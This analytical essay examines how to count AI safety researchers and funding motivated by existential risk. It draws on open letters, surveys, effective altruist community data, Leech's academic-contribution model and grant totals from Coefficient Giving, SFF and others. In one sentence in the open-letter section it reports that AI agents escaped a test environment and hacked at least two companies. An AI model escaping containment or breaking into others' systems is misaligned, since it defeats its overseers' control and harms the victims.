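Many researchers have also signed public statements about AI risk. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the letter had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day.

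The letter never mentions extinction, so a signature alone doesn't show that any of its 1,200 signatories is motivated by existential risk. The signatories warn that AI could advance beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and ask only for preparation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the letter, praised this wording in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

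Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute liked the wording less. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI models that break into other companies' computers, while signers could have the end of humanity in mind. Some signers may have been thinking of break-ins too. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

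Signers could leave comments, which confirm that their reasons varied. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the day the letter came out, lists 1,134 signers and 70 comments. One Anthropic employee mentioned jobs, democratic institutions and the environment. An OpenAI employee who works on robotics wanted the United States to keep its lead. Another person at Anthropic wrote that developing technology shouldn't require a leap of faith about "our continued survival".

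Besides giving a reason for his signature, Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had devoted his career to the safety of highly capable AI because such AI could go very well or very badly for humanity. Counting researchers by motive requires statements like this, although "very badly" might include disasters that are not existential.

Most people who explain why they signed a statement don't say what motivates their work. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, answered critics who suspected signers of wanting to hype their companies' products or keep out competitors. He wrote that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed the signers he knew were sincere. The signers may all be sincere, but a person can sincerely want governments to prepare for a slowdown and still have a job making a chatbot faster.

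The list is also a poor sample of safety researchers. It includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, but no one at universities or nonprofits, because only employees of AI companies could sign. Even at Anthropic, only 9.8% of staff had signed by the evening of July 28, according to a calculation that Mowshowitz quotes. The rest may still care about existential risk, since some may not have heard of the letter yet and others may have disagreed with its request.

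The best evidence about why people sign such letters comes from a study of an earlier letter, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned about existential risk. The letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

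Most of the contributors did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described, and almost none had much hope that the pause would happen. They wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

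Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a university course, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been more eager to reply. But they found more than a few clear cases, and a few are enough to show that a signature is weak evidence of a motive.

A letter that names extinction is better evidence of what its signers believe. In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement, quoted by Field, that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Signing it shows that someone takes the risk seriously, but she might have chosen the same research even if she didn't.

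### How well people know their own reasons

People can give a wrong answer even when asked directly about their motives, because they don't always know why they do things. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favored the one on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior with a plausible theory instead of a memory of what caused it.

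A safety researcher might also misstate her motives without lying. Suppose she joined a research group because two friends worked there and the office was near her home. Five years later, she has read a lot about extinction, all her colleagues worry about it, and it seems to her an obvious reason for being there.

However, people choose careers more deliberately than stockings. They spend months on the decision, discuss it with others and sometimes turn down better-paid work. They can probably report whether they considered existential risk, so self-reports should work best with the contributing-motive rule, as they did in Olah's case.

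Researchers may also know their reasons and misreport them. A researcher has reason to exaggerate her worry about extinction if she hopes for a grant from a funder who shares it, as Ngo feared, and to hide it if she wants the respect of colleagues who laugh at "doomers". Of the 1,134 signers on akrolsmir's list, 267 are anonymous, so nearly a quarter were willing to support even a mild letter only if their names were hidden.

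People probably shade their answers in different directions depending on who is asking. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned that knowing he considered the risk high might have influenced respondents. A survey from a company's public relations office might have the opposite effect.

Anonymity would help, and so would varying the sponsor's name at random and comparing the answers. In 2022, AI Impacts similarly sent out invitations with different logos and affiliations, and found no systematic difference in response rates. If 60% of people reported the motive to a safety organization and 40% to a university statistics department, the gap would give some idea of how much the sponsor affects the answers, though it wouldn't show which figure was closer to the truth.

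### A questionnaire about motive

Five questions would be enough to measure the existential-risk motive under all three rules. Respondents should see them one at a time and be unable to go back.

1. Over the past three months, what share of a full-time job did you spend on research aimed at preventing harm from AI systems? (People who answer zero stop here.)
2. Why do you do this research? Please list all your reasons.
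3. Which of the following are reasons why you do this research? Please don't tick things that you care about but that aren't reasons for doing it.
   - I find the problems interesting.
   - I need the pay or want the career.
   - I like the people I work with.
   - I want to reduce harm that AI is already causing.
   - I want to make AI products work better.
   - I want to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential.
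   - I have another reason.
4. Which of the reasons you ticked is the strongest? (People can also answer "I can't tell".)
5. Suppose you became certain tomorrow that AI posed no risk of extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Your pay, funding and colleagues stayed the same. Would you still be doing this research a year from now? (People can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".)

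The first question makes it possible to count FTEs as well as people. The second comes before any mention of extinction, so the answers show who brings up existential risk unprompted. The reasons in the third should appear in random order, because people tend to favor the options they see first.

Anyone who ticks the reason about extinction in question 3 counts under the contributing-motive rule. Those who also choose it in question 4 count under the primary-motive rule, and those who also answer "no" to question 5 count under the but-for rule. Question 5 holds funding and colleagues fixed. Otherwise, a researcher might answer "no" only because she expects a donor worried about extinction to stop paying her, and her answer would reflect the donor's motive instead of her own.

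Uncertain answers should turn the count into a range. Suppose 200 safety researchers reply and 120 of them tick extinction risk as a reason for their work. Of those 120, 70 call it their strongest reason and 20 can't tell. When asked whether they would stop the research without that reason, 45 say yes and 30 don't know. The count is then 120 under the contributing-motive rule, 70 to 90 under the primary-motive rule and 45 to 75 under the but-for rule.

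## Membership of effective altruist and rationalist communities

The effective altruist and rationalist communities were the first to take existential risk from AI seriously. Counting their members is easier than surveying researchers, because members publicly sign pledges, post on forums and register for conferences. But effective altruism is a loose movement without a membership roll, so anyone counting has to decide what makes someone a member. Adding separate totals for effective altruists and rationalists would also count many people twice, because the two communities overlap.

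### Four tests of membership

The strictest common test is whether people call themselves effective altruists. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, did so in a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Nobody knows how many others would meet this test. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* describes effective altruists as a hidden and fluctuating population with no complete list to sample from. Rethink Priorities runs the main survey of the movement, and many of the people it would like to reach don't respond.

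Forum use is easier to measure. Sarah's *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* reports that the EA Forum had about 4,500 logged-in users a month and 13,700 over the year to September 2023. The total was probably between 20,000 and 30,000, because about half the traffic came from people who hadn't logged in. But people can read the forum without being committed to effective altruism, and some readers may be critics of the movement.

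Other counts use attendance at events or fellowships. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, which Transformer says is more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Three of the Anthropic employees were recruiters, who may have gone to hire. Attendance also depends on how well organizers do their jobs. Zach and Oscar report in *Building sustainable momentum* that the number of people taking part in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programs rose by 20–25% in 2025 after falling for two years. A count based on attendance would have risen even if no researcher's reasons for working on safety had changed.

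Under the broadest test, everyone who works at an organization with links to the movement counts as a member, including an engineer who has never heard of effective altruism.

Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, wanted to know how many people in or around the effective altruist movement worked on AI safety. His *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) includes several overlapping lists that show how much the choice of list matters.

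| How people got on the list | People |
|---|---|
| Posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018 and worked on alignment full-time | 37 |
| Posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018 | 94 |
| Published research that appeared in a review of AI safety work in 2019 | about 110 |
| Joined an AI safety discussion group run by 80,000 Hours | 400 |
| Appeared in AI Watch, a database of people in the field | 778 |

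The longest list has 21 times as many people as the shortest. Leech warned that the discussion group consisted almost entirely of junior people, and that AI Watch included many who were inactive or worked on other existential risks.

### Being known to the right people

The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that writers must gain "significant trust" from existing members to join, and that the moderators say working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A count of people who post there will therefore miss some professional alignment researchers.

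Personal ties also help determine who is part of the community. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. When David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which makes its criticism of the community's closeness a little more credible.

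The same closeness can put outsiders off. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' old wariness of the community to the suspicion people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A professor who felt that way might have stayed away from the community despite fearing extinction as much as anyone on LessWrong.

Ahmed and colleagues define their "epistemic community" by a shared outlook, so people can belong without accepting a label or attending a conference. That seems a better description of how the field works than any list of names, but it makes counting harder because someone has to judge how much of the outlook a person must share.

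### Effective altruists with other priorities

Many effective altruists care most about global poverty or animal welfare, so counting every member as motivated by existential risk will overstate how many are.

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and, separately, about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. To qualify, the effective altruists had to be spending more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. They rated how promising they found each cause on a five-point scale, and later predicted how the community as a whole would answer.

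On average, respondents rated AI risk 3.84 out of 5 and predicted that the community would rate it 4.43. They expected the community to rank AI and other existential risks highest, but they themselves favored global health, animal welfare, and work on comparing causes and giving effectively. Only about a quarter agreed that the movement should focus mainly on causes concerned with the long-term future, but respondents predicted that more than 40% would. Members' guesses about each other's priorities are therefore poor evidence of how many people are motivated by existential risk.

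One critic objected that "promising" is ambiguous. A person might call a small, undeveloped cause promising because it has room to grow, and still think that a large, established one should come first. A bigger problem for a count of AI safety researchers is that AE Studio excluded people who do technical alignment work from its sample of effective altruists. The survey shows that many members are lukewarm about AI risk, but it leaves out the members such a count would include.

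In the movement's newest survey, about 1,850 people answered a clearer question, rating how high a priority each cause should be when the movement allocates its resources (Pedersen and Moss, *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*).

| Cause | Share who called it a top priority |
|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% |
| Animal welfare | 21% |
| Biosecurity | 15% |
| Mental health | 5% |

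These shares add up to 106%, so some people gave more than one cause the highest rating. About 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority. A counter who assumed that every respondent gave AI the highest rating would be wrong for 65% of them, and one who assumed only that they all considered it very important would be wrong for about 30%. The question asked how the movement should spend its resources, not why respondents do their jobs, so neither figure is exactly the error rate a counter needs. "AI risks" can also include disasters that humanity would survive.

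*Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan, 2026) found that respondents who described themselves as highly engaged rated AI risks higher than the others did. They would also give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, a category that included global catastrophic risks, while less engaged respondents would give 29.7%. The whole sample would give 35.0% to these causes, slightly less than the 36.6% for causes that help people in the near term. AE Studio looked for a similar pattern and found that people who had been in the movement longer were no more interested in AI risk. The two results are compatible, since people can be in the movement for years without being highly engaged.

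Effective altruists who do AI safety research are probably much more worried about AI than the movement's average member, because members choose their work partly by cause. Suppose there are 2,000 effective altruists, of whom 700 put AI risks first. If one in ten of those 700 does AI safety research, and one in a hundred of the other 1,300 does, the movement has 70 safety researchers who put AI risks first and 13 who don't. That is 84% of its safety researchers, compared with 35% of its members. I made up the two rates, but unless they are nearly equal, surveys of the whole movement will exaggerate how many of its safety researchers have other priorities.

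### People who refuse the label

Counting members also misses people who share many of the movement's concerns but say they don't belong to it. Anthropic's leaders are the best-documented example.

In March 2025, Wired asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, about effective altruism. She said she was no expert on it, didn't "identify with that terminology" and thought the term was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

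A post on the EA Forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (2025), replied with a list of connections. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded two of the movement's best-known organizations and had joined Anthropic that January. Her brother, Dario Amodei, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of income, and Askell was the 67th. All three people then serving on the trust that helps govern the company had worked for organizations in the movement or received grants through them. The post objected to what it described as an attempt to hide strong ties. It suggested that the Amodeis could say, without adopting the label themselves, that many people at Anthropic are motivated by the movement's principles.

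The replies were divided. One commenter couldn't see how Daniela Amodei's claim not to be an expert could be anything but a lie, and quoted her 2017 wedding page, where the couple said they were excited about effective altruism. Another thought it was unfair to use someone's wedding website against them. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote that the quotes alone gave "a pretty misleading picture", since many colleagues did too. But the employee had some sympathy for people whose words a journalist had selected, and pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists.

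Daniela Amodei later gave TIME a softer answer, comparing her position to that of someone who overlaps with a political ideology without having "a political affiliation". In *anormative's quick takes*, the forum user anormative called this a notable change. Others replied that the underlying position was the same and that both statements were public relations. One of them also thought the new version was more accurate.

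None of this reveals why either Amodei works on AI, but it does show how much a count depends on the test for membership. Counting only people who call themselves effective altruists would exclude Daniela Amodei and also Dario Amodei, who says he isn't part of the movement, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026). Counting people who signed the pledge would include him, along with at least 50 current and former employees, investors and executives, a Wall Street Journal figure repeated in Madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός* (2026). But he signed in 2010, as a graduate student, when the pledge's founders were asking people to fight global poverty, so his signature is good evidence that he wanted to give money away but almost no evidence of his views on AI.

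People have reasons unrelated to their beliefs about extinction for not calling themselves effective altruists. In 2024, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors and an early investor in Anthropic, received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. A participant in the discussion of *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, a forum post named after his collapsed company, compared an effective altruist admitting to being one to a liberal Episcopalian, who might prefer not to mention being a Christian to someone who has only heard of Mormons.

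Since then, the label has also become politically risky. Official accounts of the U.S. Defense Department spread a slogan that translates as "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026). If that makes researchers less open about their ties, the number of self-described effective altruists in AI safety could fall even if researchers' motives stay the same. This makes the label especially unreliable for measuring trends. Mann's blog post dates from 2019, before the fraud, and someone with the same views might not publish it today.

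### Leech's model of 2020

Leech built a model to test whether AI safety was as neglected as effective altruists thought. He used "EA safety" to mean all work by independent researchers and organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. He compared it with the work of academics who mostly had other goals but whose results might help people control a very advanced AI system. Perhaps a third of EA safety took place at universities, which he left out of the academic total to avoid counting it twice.

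This division is based on workplace, so an engineer on DeepMind's safety team who just liked the problems would count as EA safety, while a professor who feared extinction would usually count as academia. Leech's model therefore can't measure how much research is motivated by existential risk, although it is one of the few attempts to compare the community with everyone else.

To estimate the academic part, he multiplied the number of academics working on AI by SR, the share of their work that is relevant to long-term safety:

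SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that aims at making systems more capable.
- S is the share of AI work that aims at short-term safety, such as making existing systems reliable.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

The first part of the formula covers work that is useful by accident. For example, making an image classifier more accurate might also make it harder to fool, which might help with a much more advanced system. The second part covers research that was about safety from the start.

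For example, suppose C is 90%, S is 5%, and CS and SL are both 10% (my values, not Leech's). The first part is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.009, and the second is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, so SR is 1.4%. Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If there were 90,000, 1.4% would be the equivalent of 1,260 people.

Leech then assumed that this academic work was 80% less effective, per unit, than work aimed directly at advanced AI. That reduces the 1,260 to 252, which is still more than twice the 110 or so researchers in the 2019 review. He concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude as the community's, even though he had left out industry and every academic field outside computer science.

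The result depends heavily on SL, which multiplies both parts of the formula. Halving SL halves the academic contribution, and anyone who thinks that work on today's systems teaches nothing about advanced ones can set it to zero. Leech acknowledged this. The formula also assumes that accidentally useful work carries over to advanced systems as well as deliberate safety research does, which seems generous. If it carries over only half as well, the 1,260 in the example falls to 855.

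One commenter thought the comparison proved too little, since nobody would deny that animal welfare is neglected just because many academics study animals. The analogy is good against a raw headcount of academics, but weaker against Leech's formula, which excludes almost 99% of academic AI work in the example before applying any discount. Leech later wrote that he thought "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

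### Counting people or counting value

Shlegeris replied that there was about a 30% chance Leech was roughly right, but that Leech had more likely been too kind to academia. He thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will rarely help much with its central problems. He estimated that EA safety did about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

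Leech agreed that weighting by value was "clearly better" than counting heads, but said he had counted heads because it was easier. The two methods can give opposite answers about the same people. If EA safety consists of 110 researchers, each with a weight of 1, and academia contributes the equivalent of 1,260, then academia contributes more than 11 times as much as EA safety.

| Weight of each academic | Academic total | Share of EA safety |
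|---|---|---|
| 1 (a headcount) | 1,260 | 8% |
| 0.2 (Leech's 80% discount) | 252 | 30% |
| 0.037 (the weight needed for Shlegeris's 70%) | 47 | 70% |

With these numbers, Shlegeris's estimate implies a discount of about 96%. EA safety could have a small minority of the researchers and still produce a large majority of the value, so both figures could be correct.

Shlegeris found some support for a steeper discount in Leech's examples. Leech had named nine relevant academic contributions from about two decades, then two from EA safety in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he happened to have come across. Eleven papers recalled by one person are weak evidence for or against a steeper discount.

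A commenter who was deploying AI systems in hospital radiology argued that hospitals and companies badly need systems that keep working when conditions change, so much of the work effective altruists were funding would have happened anyway. But he also believed that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did nothing for existential safety, though a headcount would include everyone doing it. In his view, this research aimed to make users trust a system rather than to find out how the system works.

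Another commenter, who signed as Vojta, asked how much less useful a person's work is if she chooses a relevant topic without knowing that AI might pose an existential risk. He was so unsure that he could imagine a loss of 10% or of 98%. In the example, EA safety would account for 9% of the total value if every academic's work were 10% less useful, and 81% if it were 98% less useful.

A value-weighted count therefore depends on whether the person counting thinks motives matter. Someone who believes that only people worried about extinction do useful alignment research will give everyone else's work a low weight, and will then find that worried people do most of the useful research. This is a milder version of the circular reasoning that Krueger complained about in 2022. It may also explain part of his disagreement with Shlegeris, who had been weighting research by value since at least 2020.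 Krueger could be right about who did most of the work even if Shlegeris is right about who did most of the valuable work.

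## Who pays for the research

A research grant usually leaves a public record with a date and an amount, even if the researcher rejects the effective altruist label. People who count dollars by funder use those records in three steps.

1. List the funders who give money because of existential risk.
2. Add up what each of them gave for AI safety in a year.
3. Subtract anything that one fund on the list passed to another, so that no dollar counts twice.

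McAleese (2023) went through the main funders' grant databases for *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million for AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) about $4.3 million. An earlier estimate put all AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. McAleese's comparison of funders leaves out grants like the $3.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF in 2023, because the LTFF would pass the money on.

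### The latest totals

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August.

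Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people who want grants, gives a higher figure for 2025, $409 million. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, added up everything Coefficient Giving lists under two funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's AI total for 2025 is therefore $324 million, $351 million or $409 million, depending on the list. The $85 million gap between the lowest and highest totals is about two and a half times everything SFF recommended that year.

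Public lists of grants are also slow to update. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving, but the grant was still missing from its database in November. Late and unpublished grants may help explain why McAleese found only $63.6 million in Open Philanthropy grants for 2024, while Coefficient Giving now reports $168 million for that year. The two totals are probably also based on different definitions of AI safety.

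The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money that until 2026 came mainly from Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants worth $34.33 million. About 86% of that was for organizations that work on AI, though the share could be from 82% to 89% because some of them also do other work. Much of the rest was for biosecurity.

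Even the AI money wasn't all for research, since it included $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and $0.8 million for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. $9.7 million of SFF's total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, often to individuals. According to Manifund, it gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. In August 2026, its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were shutting it down.

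The three funders gave between $355 million and $440 million for AI safety in 2025, counting 86% of SFF's total and all of the LTFF's. That is at least four times what McAleese found for the same three in 2023.

### Whom to put on the list

These three are the funders usually listed as motivated by existential risk, but others now give more than SFF does. The table shows Manifund's figures for some of the larger ones.

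| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Reducing catastrophic risks from AI, among about a dozen causes |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Protection against biological and cyber threats, safety of AI models, AI's impact on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse of AI, AI welfare, cooperation between advanced AI systems |
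| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | Making advanced AI secure and beneficial, mainly through work in Asia and Europe |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, mostly by reducing existential risk from AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic science, including some AI safety |

Manifund's 2026 figures for all 13 funders in its guide add up to about $1.85 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences account for $370 million of that, so excluding them on the grounds that their aims are too broad lowers the total by a fifth. Excluding them would have made much less difference in 2025, before the OpenAI Foundation started giving.

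The funders that everyone counts also have several aims. Coefficient Giving, for example, writes mostly about catastrophic risks, and some of the risks it cites, such as a human-caused epidemic made more likely by AI, may not be existential.

SFF lets applicants ask for consideration under two special tracks, fairness and freedom. In 2025, 45% of its money was for applications that had asked for one or both. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who take a broad view of AI safety, were two of the three grant evaluators for the fairness track. But the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes fairness and freedom as among the values "essential for humanity's survival and flourishing". If Tallinn agrees, he could fund a fairness project out of concern about existential risk.

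The LTFF's successor is the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the fund's managers expect a small minority of grants to deal with subjects such as digital sentience, so counting the whole fund as AI safety funding motivated by existential risk would cause only a small error. The error could be much larger for the OpenAI Foundation. As of November 2026, outsiders couldn't check because the foundation hadn't published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience.

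### The same dollar under two names

When the LTFF closed, it had around $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to give about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund and about $2.8 million to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new process in which several donors share evaluators. Adding up the 2026 payouts of all three will count most of the $3.7 million twice, once when it leaves the LTFF and again when it reaches a researcher.

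Larger sums can be counted twice when donors share a fund. In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.1 million, of which Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. A list with separate entries for Moskovitz and SFF counts the $29.0 million twice. Similar double counting could have happened in 2023. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $21.29 million from SFF for the second half of that year, including $9.62 million organized by Lightspeed Grants, a separate program that Tallinn also paid for.

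Some donors give on the recommendation of advisers. Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million to AI work in 2025, mostly by recommending grants to wealthy donors. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that Coefficient Giving advises over 20 individual donors, partly because Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient Giving would like to see made. Coefficient Giving also points donors to Longview's funds. The same gift could therefore appear in the donor's accounts, an adviser's total and a fund's total.

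Grantees announce money that funders also report. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research organization. A count can add up either funders' payments or grantees' receipts, but mixing them would count the same money twice.

Manifund thinks the overlaps in its table don't matter much to the overall picture, which seems right for 2025. When one fund pays another, the amount counted twice can't exceed what the second fund then gives away, and the LTFF gave away only $1.2 million. Shared funds such as Lightcone Commons, which expected to grant about $45 million in its first round, will increase double counting in 2026.

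Multiyear grants probably distort the annual totals more. In 2026, Coefficient Giving announced more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Counting both grants in full adds about $138 million to the 2026 total, while spreading them evenly over their terms adds about $58 million. McAleese faced the same problem with an $11 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2021 to cover five years.

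Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures also invest in companies working on AI and biosecurity. By default they donate their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial stake in companies affected by the AI policy work they fund. According to Manifund, the foundation says these investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. A dollar invested in an AI safety company could correctly be counted as safety spending or as malaria funding, but a count of AI grants would not include it.

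### Companies and governments

Counts by funder usually leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers, because the companies don't publish it. McAleese estimated this spending by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then roughly doubling it to cover computing, offices and other costs. McAleese based the doubling on two nonprofits' tax returns, which showed total spending of 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

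For Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture, the method gave about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). If this were added to the $80 million from the three main funders, companies would have accounted for more than a quarter of the total. McAleese thought the estimate was probably too low, since companies such as OpenAI spend much more on computing than nonprofits do. The estimate was also based on an OpenAI safety team of only 5 to 20 people, so it is of little use for judging current spending.

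A more recent figure wouldn't show why the money was spent. A company that spends $50 million training its models to refuse dangerous requests may want to avoid a catastrophe, a lawsuit and an embarrassing news story. All $50 million might count under the contributing-motive rule, but none of it would under the but-for rule if fear of the lawsuit alone would have led the company to spend it.

Companies also give computing power, which is hard to value in money. In October 2026, NVIDIA committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. NVIDIA makes the chips, so its own costs may be well below $250 million.

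Government funding is no easier to classify. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute now runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a private fund for urgent projects. Nobody has published how much each backer paid, so knowing their motives wouldn't be enough to work out how much of the money was motivated by existential risk.

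The U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The program description that McAleese quotes mentions systems in "high-stakes operating environments" and finding unexpected behavior, but not extinction. On that evidence, a count by funder should include the $5 million and leave out the other $15 million. Adding the whole program to a list that already includes Open Philanthropy's contribution would count the $5 million twice.

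In a newer program called AI Forge, the NSF and the U.S. military's research agency, DARPA, pay universities to study interpretability, control and robustness. A military has reasons to want AI systems it can control even if nobody there has thought about human extinction.

McAleese also estimated how much universities contribute from sources outside effective altruism. The lower bound was $220,000 a year, counting only academics in the movement, and the upper bound was $64 million, counting others too. This almost 300-fold difference comes mostly from the choice of whom to count. McAleese's best guess was about $1 million.

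### Money that hasn't arrived

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. If Anthropic keeps its value, the pledged amount could far exceed what all existing funders give to AI safety. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new donations but is unsure how much will come or when. The LTFF's managers mentioned billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

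Anthropic's founders have pledged a share of their equity, but neither that promise nor Dario Amodei's 2010 giving pledge settles which causes will get the money. If the equity pledges produced $10 billion over ten years, AI safety would get $100 million a year at a 10% share and $600 million a year at 60%. Both percentages are invented, but nobody has better ones yet, so a count should leave the pledges out until they turn into grants.

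Even then, the founders' motives will be hard to judge, because safety research might both reduce existential risk and help Anthropic sell its models. A founder who still held some shares would gain from both.

### One project, two counts

Researchers may not share their funder's reasons for supporting their work. Coefficient Giving's staff say they have funded hundreds of people who reject some basic premise of its work on catastrophic risks, including people who doubt that AI poses such a risk at all. It has also approved $10 million to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, some of whom may join because the mathematics interests them. Conversely, a count by funder would miss a professor who is motivated by fear of extinction but funded entirely by NSF grants.

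Suppose a research project costs $1 million. A funder worried about existential risk pays 60%, and a company that wants more reliable products pays the rest. Staff motivated by existential risk do half the work, and everyone's work costs the same. Counting by funder attributes $0.6 million to existential risk, while counting by staff attributes $0.5 million. Adding the two gives $1.1 million, which is more than the project cost.

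The two figures don't determine how much of the money meets both tests. If the funder's money goes to the motivated staff first, it covers all $0.5 million of their work. If the company's $0.4 million goes to them first, the funder covers only the remaining $0.1 million. If everyone is paid from both sources in the same proportion, the funder covers 60% of the motivated staff's work, or $0.3 million.

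| Who pays the motivated staff | Both tests | Funder only | Staff only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The funder first | $0.5 million | $0.1 million | $0 | $0.4 million |
| Both in proportion | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| The company first | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $0.4 million | $0 |

The project's payroll could show which row is correct if the funder and the company pay for different people. If all the money goes into one account, there is no fact about whose money paid for which person, so the middle row is a convention.

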